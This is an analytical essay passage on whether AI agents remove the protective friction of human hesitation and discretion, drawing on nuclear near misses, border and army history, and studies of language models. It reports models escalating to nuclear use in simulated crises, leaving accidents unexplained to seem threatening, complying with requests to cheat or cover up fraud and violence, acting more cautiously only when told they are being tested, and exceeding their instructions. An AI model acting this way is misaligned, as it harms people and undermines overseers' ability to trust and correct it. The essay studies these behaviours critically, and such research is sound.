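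The main safeguard was the Soviet plan for fighting a nuclear war. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, did not plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, and that its geography made this practically impossible anyway. It expected to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it began to prepare for launching while an attack was still under way, but that too required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could not have met that condition, whoever was on duty.

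If Podvig is right, Petrov's hesitation stopped the risk at the first of several barriers, and the last barrier was a delay in the war plan that did not depend on anyone's nerve. A fast, faithful AI agent in Petrov's place would have weakened the system without causing a launch. The same agent would have been far more dangerous in a country that planned to launch on warning, especially if AI agents had also replaced the officers above it.

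Petrov's reasons for doubt were also fairly simple. A program could compare the number of missiles reported with the number expected in a real attack, and wait for radar to confirm the satellite's report. But the designers of the satellite system took pride in having computers instead of people assess the data, and their computer got it wrong. Petrov was useful because he distrusted the computer when it made an error its designers had not anticipated.

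### The near misses that people can study

These stories may give too favourable a picture of hesitation, because a nuclear crisis that ended badly would have left few people to record it. Suppose there have been twenty dangerous false alarms since 1945. If people had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the world had an 82% chance of surviving them all. If they had only a 90% chance each time, the world's chance was 12%. The survivors would see twenty successes out of twenty in either case.

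Survival is still some evidence that the chance was high, since survival was nearly seven times as likely in the safer case. Philosophers dispute whether survivors can reason this way when nobody would have been left to reason otherwise. But counting the alarms that ended safely cannot show how close each one came to disaster, so historians have to find out which checks remained, as Podvig does.

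Chatham House compared the Petrov incident with Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that raised fears in Moscow, and with the 1995 launch of a Norwegian research rocket that Russian operators thought might be a missile. The 1995 launch happened in a calmer period, so the comparison can indicate whether tension makes people misread events. All three incidents ended peacefully, so they cannot show how hesitation fails.

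The way people classify the cases introduces another bias. They remember an officer who doubted a false alarm as the hero of a near miss, but treat doubt about a real attack as an intelligence failure. A fair estimate of the value of hesitation has to include both. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers and told the operators not to worry. He acted much as Petrov did, with little time and a plausible innocent explanation, but he was wrong, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began within the hour.

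### Slow triggers and fast talk

After the Cuban crisis, the American and Soviet governments sought faster communication with each other rather than concluding that everything should be slower. During the crisis, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington from Moscow. He broadcast his final acceptance of a settlement on the radio, partly because diplomatic channels were so slow. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals.

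The hotline sped up corrections without changing the weapons. Suppose that, on average, a leader who misreads an event acts on it after 24 hours and an explanation from the other side takes 12 hours. In the race model, the explanation comes first 67% of the time. If the explanation takes half an hour on average, it comes first 98% of the time. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship. The message was useful only because it arrived before anyone had acted on a worse interpretation.

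Even so, the designers kept communication somewhat slow. The hotline carried text by teleprinter and had no voice connection, so each side had time to translate a message properly and think about the reply. AI agents could make translation and drafting much faster. That would help as long as nobody also let them shorten the time before a launch, since the argument for friction is about slowing launch decisions and gives no reason to slow communication.

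### How language models behave in simulated crises

An AI agent could also supply hesitation of its own. Researchers have studied this mainly by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries.

The early results were discouraging. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, found that all five models tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that small changes to the scenario affected the models' choices. AI companies have since replaced those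 models several times.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three much stronger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Each side committed to its choice before seeing the other's.

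In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. (King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for nuclear threats. Payne reports 95% both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with actual use.) Full nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. The other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's action with a more extreme one. None of the roughly 650 choices was a concession, even when a model was losing badly.

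The models often expressed the doubts that would make a person hesitate. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but this doubt had no visible effect on its action that turn, which was to threaten a strategic nuclear attack.

The models also did little to correct mistakes. When the accident rule made a model's action more extreme than the one it had chosen, only that model was told. Some models reasoned that an opponent who mistook the accident for a deliberate move would fear them more. A leader with a hotline could also have left an accident unexplained, but Johnson used his to explain the situation.

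GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The deadline limited the number of turns, but the models had as long to think about each turn as before. With a deadline, a side still behind on the last turn was certain to lose, so it had little to lose by escalating. The same problem appears at the end of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. The result suggests that an ultimatum can remove a model's restraint even if the model has plenty of time to consider it.

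### Rules, prompts and the urge to act

The rules of the game encouraged escalation. After each turn, territory generally shifted towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two. A large enough lead won the game, and mutual destruction followed only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn. A side that held back therefore lost territory, even if its opponent was also willing to hold back. Payne's rules did not reward shared restraint in the way that depositors who all wait are rewarded by keeping their money. His results show that models will use nuclear weapons when that is a good way to win, which is worrying, but they are weaker evidence of what models would do in a crisis where both sides mainly want to avoid a war.

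League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, removed some of that encouragement. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute, let them set their own aims, and let them describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But giving that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear use.

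That result fits the friction argument's description of a faithful agent. The instruction stated what the principal wanted but not what the principal would not sacrifice to get it, which a frightened human leader would probably fill in. But League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and they say they cannot tell whether the objectives or the models' own tendencies caused the escalation. They cite Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame the training text, in which threats and nuclear strategy are common and examples of de-escalation are relatively scarce. An essay in War on the Rocks also rejects the conclusion that Payne's games prove AI must make crises more dangerous.

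Some evidence suggests that the training text matters. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. In one version, the model's side was certain to win even without launching, but GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in every English run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

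Sonnet never launched when Touchent gave it the same prompt in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. Sonnet's English reasoning is consistent with this explanation, since it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral language unprompted, compared with 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Sonnet's restraint is closer to human hesitation than anything in Payne's games, because it held back more often when the launch was less necessary. Five of the nine models showed little or no such restraint.

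A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found that models chose to use nuclear weapons far less often. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions on nuclear policy. In crises, the models' options ranged from not escalating, through threatening or using conventional force, to threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

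Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and its behaviour depended heavily on the situation.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Nuclear-armed rival, no deadline | 17% of its games |
| Payne | Nuclear-armed rival, deadline | All of its games |
| Touchent | Rival unable to retaliate, instruction to win | 100% of English runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single decisions in crises written by experts | Under 2% of answers |

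The figures measure slightly different things, because a model gets many chances to use the weapons in a game but only one when asked a single question. Touchent also told the reasoning models to keep their reasoning short. Even so, calling GPT-5.2 restrained or reckless would be meaningless without describing the game.

The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got five identical answers on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. The question was the same each time, so new evidence could not justify the variation.

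It is also unclear how well these results predict behaviour outside a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average answer was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the models that he was testing their alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

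The extra sentence also changed what influenced the answers. Without it, the chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties mattered most for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, while the weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. A developer can apparently make a model more cautious with a single sentence, but a model that seems cautious in a safety test may be less cautious when nobody mentions testing.

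### People in games, and in real crises

One objection is that nothing is at stake in a game. A model that destroys an imaginary country may be playing as a person would, and some of the prompts encourage this. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game framing could therefore have made the models more aggressive than they would be in a real decision.

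People escalate in games as well. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had played the same simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. Both the students and the models generally chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, though the students' choices were moderate compared with the models'. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, so they became worse stand-ins for people as the crisis went on.

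League and Dawson warn that games give human players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. Players have come to play, and a session in which everybody waits for more information is dull. They are therefore a poor substitute for leaders in a real crisis, who may have strong reasons to do nothing. Even if a model showed as much restraint as students in a simulation, it might show less than Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962.

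A language model that referees a game as well as playing it can itself cause escalation. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the model's words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the referee describes a cautious move as a humiliating failure, the next move may be more violent, however restrained the players are. Payne's fixed rules avoid this problem but build in a reward for escalation. Matlin recommends using such games to find weaknesses in AI agents, not to prove that an agent is safe.

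Payne offers two explanations for the contrast between his models and history. Models may reason about nuclear war without the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Or human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because people have only seen crises that ended without nuclear war. The games cannot show which explanation is correct. If the second is, the models are less unusual, but human hesitation is also a less reliable safeguard than the friction argument claims.

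The studies also leave out the main difficulty Arkhipov and Petrov faced, which was deciding whether an attack was happening at all. The models mostly received a description of a crisis and had to decide how far to escalate. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their answer options did not include asking for more information, although that is the most natural way to hesitate. A closer test would vary how many sensors confirmed a warning and let the models wait, with some penalty for delay.

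### Building an agent that hesitates

An engineer can build an AI agent that waits when the evidence is thin. A rule that two different types of sensor must agree would have caught the 1983 false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds. The agent would apply the rule with the same care at any hour, and a searchlight wouldn't blind it. The results on prompts and languages suggest that developers can also strengthen a more general reluctance, at least in models that already have some.

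A fixed rule would cover only the doubts its writers had thought of, and Petrov's computer failed for that reason. A general reluctance is more flexible but easier to lose. In the games, an instruction to settle a dispute on one side's terms, or a deadline that made defeat certain, was enough to overcome it.

A government may also not want its agent to hesitate. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it at little risk. A government that saw its agent lose that way would have a reason to make it bolder, and its rival would then have less reason to keep its own agent cautious. Even if both governments preferred hesitant agents, they could both end up with bold ones unless each could check what the other had installed.

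## Discretion: people who bend or refuse instructions

A person who uses discretion does something other than what they were told, while someone who hesitates may eventually comply. Organisations depend on discretion more than they usually admit, and some of the clearest evidence comes from staff who deliberately stop using it.

### When everyone follows the rules

In a work-to-rule protest, employees do exactly what the rules require. French railway workers, who were not allowed to strike, once used a law that required train crews to make sure every bridge was safe and to consult each other if in doubt. They inspected every bridge and consulted each other about each one, so the trains ran late. Austrian postal workers normally accepted an item without weighing it if it was obviously light enough. During their dispute they weighed everything, as the rules required, and by the second day unweighed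 mail filled the office.

None of these workers broke a rule. The railway and the post office had been running smoothly because staff skipped rules when following them served no purpose, and nobody had written down when to do so. An AI agent that treated every rule as binding would lack this judgement unless training had instilled it or somebody had worked out how to state it.

The comparison is limited because protesters choose the most obstructive reading of a rule, which a faithful agent has no reason to do. Much of the disruption also came from the time people need to weigh a parcel or inspect a bridge, and software that did these things in a moment could follow the same rules without delaying anybody. Literal obedience is more dangerous when the instruction itself does harm, as with the selling program in the flash crash, and efficiency then makes the harm worse.

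Slow obedience can also expose a bad rule. In 1984, French and Italian customs officers caused huge traffic jams by inspecting every vehicle at their borders. The protests contributed to discussions that led to the Schengen Agreement, which abolished many border checks within Europe. If machines had inspected the vehicles quickly, governments would have had less reason to question the checks.

### Bornholmer Strasse and Mukden

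On the evening of 9 November 1989, Günter Schabowski, a member of East Germany's ruling Politburo, mistakenly told a press conference that East Germans could cross into the West immediately. Harald Jäger was the officer in charge of passport control at Berlin's Bornholmer Strasse crossing. According to KALW's *The Man Who Disobeyed His Boss And Opened The Berlin Wall* (2014), 10 to 20 people came at first, and the crowd soon grew to 10,000. Jäger telephoned his superior, who told him to send the people away. He was then ordered to let some of the rowdier ones out, with a stamp in their passports barring their return. Their departure only excited the others. At 11:30 p.m. he told his guards to raise the barrier and let everyone through.

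Accounts differ on how far Jäger disobeyed. KALW reports that he had orders not to let more people through, while the Taipei Times (2014) describes him as acting without clear orders. According to The Japan Times (2014), his commanders told him to sort it out for himself. Jäger said he would never have opened the gate without Schabowski's announcement. After hours of asking for guidance, he chose between two incompatible signals from his government.

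An agent that followed the most recent order would have kept the gate shut, with 46 armed guards facing the crowd. Jäger feared that people would get hurt even if nobody fired. It is impossible to know whether anyone would have been hurt, and the border might have opened that night without him. Another former officer, Heinz Schäfer, claimed in 2009 that he had opened a crossing south of the city a few hours earlier.

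Officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, also acted without orders, with far worse results. On 18 September 1931 they set off a small explosion beside the railway near the city of Mukden. Colonel Seishirō Itagaki and Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara had planned it as a pretext for an invasion. When the war minister in Tokyo sent a general to restrain them, they acted sooner than planned. The explosion did so little damage that a train passed over the spot minutes later. The army blamed the Chinese, occupied Mukden within a day and overran Manchuria's main cities within five months. The army's commander, who had not approved the plan, was appalled at first but then endorsed it.

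(The U.S. State Department's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine* is more cautious about who planted the bomb, and mentions the officers' role only as something others suspected.)

Orbach (2017), in *Curse on this country*, describes the imperial Japanese army as one of the most disobedient in the world, despite its soldiers' reputation for blind obedience. Godart (2019), reviewing the book, explains why each act of disobedience encouraged the next. Tokyo found it difficult to punish officers who had won territory, or to reverse what they had done, so others expected to get away with the same thing. Senior officers planned the early plots, middle-ranking officers planned the Mukden Incident, and junior lieutenants planned the rebellion of February 1936. Godart thinks Orbach is too quick to connect this disobedience to the Pacific War, which also depended on many other decisions,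 including Chinese ones.

In both cases, officers acting on their own judgement took a drastic step that their superiors could not undo. But Jäger repeatedly asked for instructions and acted openly, and his decision made violence less likely, whereas Itagaki and Ishiwara concealed their plan and started a war. Discretion allows a wider range of outcomes, good and bad. It protects people only if those who depart from their orders usually do so to prevent harm, which discretion itself does not guarantee.

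One remedy would be to let agents refuse an order but never take a drastic step without one. That rule would have allowed what Arkhipov and Petrov did and forbidden the Mukden plot, but it would also have forbidden Jäger to open the gate. If he had only refused to use force, the gate would have stayed shut and the crowd would have kept growing.

Historians also disagree about how far the Mukden officers defied their principal. Sadako Ogata saw the invasion as essentially the army's independent action. James Crowley argued that the officers and the civilian leaders shared overall aims. James Weland argued that senior commanders tacitly let the plotters go ahead. Godart describes a broad understanding that Japan should keep expanding, with no defined limit. If so, the officers were pursuing a vague goal by means that nobody in Tokyo had to order or even hear about.

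### Asking a machine to cheat

AI agents make it easy to give vague instructions of this kind. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people take advantage of this. In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, so someone who reported ten sixes gained an extra 25 cents.

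Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program, which they instructed by specifying what to report for each number, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
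| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same figures for those who did.

The figure for the dial depends partly on a strict definition, under which only the "maximize accuracy" position counted as honest and even the next one counted as partial cheating. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the false reports, so the definition does not explain the whole effect. In the die-roll task, people cheated more the less explicit their instructions had to be. But in the games about shared losses, deciding in advance sometimes made people more generous, so delegation evidently does not push behaviour in one direction.

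In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than humans. In a similar experiment about tax, people intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small difference. Having to put a dishonest request into words apparently restrained people about as much when a machine would read it as when a human would.

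The human and AI agents differed much more. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them a bonus for matching what the principal wanted. Another 869 carried out instructions for the tax task, in which the tax went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents fully complied with about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible. Language models complied with about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

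People therefore gave up money to avoid cheating on a stranger's behalf, although the bonus in the die-roll task was at most 50 cents. Refusing would be much harder for an employee who might lose their job. The experiment shows that many people have some reluctance to cheat that these models lacked, but it is weak evidence of how many would refuse a powerful employer.

### Do newer models refuse more often?

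The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old. Llama carried out 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests and the other three carried out 98%. The most effective warning Köbis and colleagues tried was a sentence at the end of the user's own instructions, which said the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". A user who wants to cheat has no reason to add it. General reminders about honesty worked well on GPT-4, the oldest of the four, but the others still mostly cheated.

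*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models, including newer ones, on more serious crimes. It placed each model in a simulated company, told it to protect the company's profits, and gave it instructions that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve models followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven of those did so in every run. The four that resisted were Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2.

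The researchers developed the scenario on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied, so it may elicit bad behaviour more easily from some models than from others. Still, the result suggests that a model's developer matters at least as much as its release date. All four models that resisted came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and one of them was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had readily cheated over a few cents. A model that refuses to hide a violent crime can evidently still be willing to tell a small lie for its user, as plenty of human employees would be.

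### Many hands

The most serious worry about lost discretion is abuse of power, though petty cheating by obedient machines could also add up to a lot. According to the "many hands" argument, large abuses have needed many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse. A leader who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs officials to falsify the count and soldiers to clear the streets. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's published description of how it wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn that replacing such people with AI could remove an important check.

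Suppose an order needs the cooperation of all *N* people who receive it, and each independently refuses with probability *r*. The chance that everyone complies is

(1 − *r*)^*N*

If 100 people each have a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 0.6%. A large operation could therefore fail even if nearly everyone obeys.

This makes the protection look stronger than it has often been. In July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp offered the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit in occupied Poland, a chance to stay out of a massacre of Jews at Józefów. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at once. More dropped out after the shooting began, but the rest still murdered about 1,500 people. The refusals did not stop the massacre because Trapp did not need everyone. In the example above, if 80 of the 100 people are enough,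 the order is almost certain to succeed.

People's refusals also depend on one another. Soldiers are more likely to refuse an order if they see others refuse than if nobody has. Needing many people to carry out an order offers the most protection when the leader can't easily replace them, or when the first refusals encourage more.

Adding AI agents to a chain can reduce the number of refusals, even though each added agent could itself refuse. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gave models harmful tasks that they could pass to a subordinate model, and found that having a subordinate made models less likely to refuse. The GPT and Gemini models usually tried to remove the harmful part before passing a task on. They passed on plainly harmful instructions in only 2% of tasks, but subordinates fully carried out 37% of the tasks for GPT and 29% for Gemini, because the rewriting often left enough of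 the harmful request in place. Claude did better when it had a subordinate, as 4% of the tasks were fully carried out, compared with 20% when it worked alone. These percentages are based on only 49 tasks, so small differences mean little.

### Three written substitutes

Developers and lawyers have proposed ways to restore some discretion. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some instructions. Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, compares it to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who will not break antitrust law. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", a passage that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* singles out as striking. Claude may openly object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. These limits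 rule out anything like the Mukden plot.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed a different standard, under which developers would design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve their principals. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the existing law of agency, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law and are accountable if they break it. Without that duty, a principal could profit from an agent's crimes while other people suffered the harm. An AI agent does not fear prison, so its designers would have to build the restraint into it.

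OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives more weight to what the user wants. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "Chain of Command" at the Spec's core that determines which instructions apply. In October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including harm minimisation and honesty, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people want, but models need judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Human oversight and firm boundaries set by OpenAI still apply.

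Following the intent behind an instruction is a good way to avoid overly literal obedience. An agent that understands why a post office weighs parcels will not insist on weighing a postcard, and an agent told to sell shares "without regard to price" might ask whether its owner really means any price. This helps less when the principal intends the harm. Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" in order to cheat has made his intention fairly clear, so a model's reason to refuse would have to come from its other values or OpenAI's boundaries.

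Obeying the law would have prevented the Mukden plot, because the officers had no authority to start a war. It would probably also have kept the gate shut at Bornholmer Strasse, because the new travel rules still required people to apply for permission. A government that wants to abuse its power may also be able to change the law first. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to software. A legal duty also doesn't ensure that agents comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that framing, context and social signals all affect whether agents follow rules.

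None of the three proposals does much about panics. Withdrawing savings from a shaky bank is legal, a depositor who asks to do it usually means it, and nobody is seizing power. An AI agent could talk a client out of selling at the bottom of a crash, as a human adviser might, but an agent that refused to return a customer's money for the good of the bank would be betraying him. The proposals would make up for the loss of people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing, but not for the loss of most of the friction that keeps depositors and traders from acting all at once.

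### When every copy refuses

The similarity between copies of one model affects refusals too. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of objecting to a certain kind of order, and all its copies respond the same way. If 100 copies receive the order, there is a 95% chance that all of them comply, compared with 0.6% for 100 people who each independently have a 5% chance of refusing. The average number of refusals is five in both cases, but the copies either all refuse or all comply.

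This could make AI agents a much better safeguard than people. If a developer trains a model to refuse to falsify an election, every copy refuses, including those in jobs that would otherwise have gone to clerks too frightened to refuse. But if the training fails, or somebody finds a prompt that gets round it, the safeguard disappears everywhere. Askell and colleagues note that copies of a model make highly correlated choices and that consistent mistakes compound.

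In practice, copies of a model vary somewhat, since models often answer the same question differently when asked again. But random variation is a weak substitute for independent judgement, because a principal can keep asking. If a model randomly refuses an order 95% of the time, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting it to comply at least once. By contrast, a soldier who has refused once will remember the order and may tell others about it.

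A principal can also replace an AI agent that refuses with another in minutes, whereas Jäger's superiors would have had to send another officer through a crowd of thousands to replace him. Köbis and colleagues found in a supplementary study that people choosing among agents preferred those with a record of dishonest reports, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Seven of the 16 models in *I must delete the evidence* always followed the criminal instructions, so a principal who meets a refusal may not need to try many others. A few careful developers can therefore provide only limited protection unless other developers take the same care or the law requires them to.

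Agents can also refuse wrongly. If a parliament passed an unusual but lawful emergency tax, a model might mistake it for an illegitimate seizure of property. If five out of 100 human tax officials made that mistake, their colleagues could do the work, but if every official were a copy of the model, collection would stop until the developer changed it or the government found a replacement. Refusing could be the drastic choice during a bank rescue or an evacuation, even though it may look cautious.

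Using models from several developers would restore some variety, as would keeping people in a few essential positions or requiring them to approve certain actions. Each of these measures would reduce the speed and convenience that made delegation attractive.

### Are AI agents faithful?

The friction argument assumes that AI agents follow instructions more literally than people do. The dishonesty experiments partly support this, since the models were much more likely to cheat when told to. But an agent given a broad goal has to interpret it. In the early trials for *I must delete the evidence*, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated outright that it was covering up fraud and violence for the sake of the company's profits. It had to connect that general aim to a particular crime. The owner of such an agent may therefore never have to give an incriminating instruction.

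AI agents do not always obey either. In several tests and real incidents in 2026, they acted outside their instructions, which is a different danger from excessive obedience. This does not refute the friction argument, but it means the argument is a less complete account of the risk. An agent that exceeds its instructions has some freedom of action, as the Mukden officers did, but that freedom does not necessarily make it more likely to refuse a harmful order.

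Stricter training in obedience might stop an agent from exceeding its instructions, but could make it more willing to carry out bad ones. Training it to rely on its own judgement could have the opposite effect. Anthropic's rule that Claude may refuse openly but not resist is an attempt to avoid both dangers, and it depends on the people in charge responding well to a refusal. On the night the Wall opened, Jäger's superiors had hours of warning from him but did nothing useful with it.

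## Rules that put delay back

A rule can make people and machines wait, but it cannot give them the doubt or conscience that might have made a person hold back. Stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall, banks hold suspicious payments, and in 1913 and 1914 the United States signed treaties that required a long wait before war. Delays under such rules range from less than a millisecond to a year.

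### How long a pause should last

Suppose again that a false alarm takes 15 minutes on average to expose. By the earlier formula for a minimum delay, a binding pause catches a share *s* of false alarms if it lasts

15 × ln[1/(1 − *s*)] minutes

where ln is the natural logarithm. To catch 95% of them, the pause must last 15 × ln 20, or about 45 minutes. Catching 99% takes 69 minutes. Halving the number that slip through always adds about ten minutes.

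The pause also holds up anyone who is responding to a real danger. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are false, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *k* the cost of each minute's delay when the danger is real. The average cost of a pause of *d* minutes is then

*pL* exp(−*d*/15) + (1 − *p*)*kd*

The total is lowest when one more minute would save exactly as much as it costs, which happens at

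*d* = 15 × ln{*pL*/[15(1 − *p*)*k*]}

Whether 45 minutes is the right length therefore depends heavily on how common false alarms are.

| Share of alarms that are false | Loss from a mistaken action at which 45 minutes is the best length |
|---|---|
| 90% | As bad as delaying a justified action by 33 minutes |
| 50% | As bad as delaying it by 5 hours |
| 10% | As bad as delaying it by 45 hours |

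For a nuclear launch the loss is so large that the formula gives a very long pause. But the formula treats every minute of delay as equally harmful. If incoming missiles would destroy a country's own missiles in 20 minutes, a 45-minute pause amounts to a ban on launching them before the attack lands. A government whose submarines would survive the attack might sensibly want such a ban, but it would be giving up the option to launch those missiles rather than just postponing it.

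Designers can reduce the cost by letting the pause end early if independent evidence confirms the danger.

### Halting a whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers provide the most evidence on imposed delay. American exchanges adopted them in 1988, after the October 1987 crash. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. During a pause, investors can read the news, raise cash and enter orders for the auctions that restart trading.

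The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the covid pandemic spread.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), which studied these halts at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so its members were partly judging their own system. Three of the halts came within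 six minutes of the opening bell, when trading is usually most hectic, so the market would probably have calmed somewhat anyway.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares price changes around the halts more formally. It finds that prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest, which is some evidence that the pause brought in buyers.

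Prices fell further after all four halts. This doesn't mean the halts failed, because the bad news about the pandemic was true and no pause could have corrected it.

China's experience with circuit breakers was much worse. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The rule applied to rises as well as falls, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The rule closed the market on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again that Thursday. SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports that Thursday's pause began at 9:42 a.m. and that the market shut for the day at around 10. That left about three minutes of trading between the two halts.

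The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" but denied that the mechanism was the main reason for the slump, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts told reporters that the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

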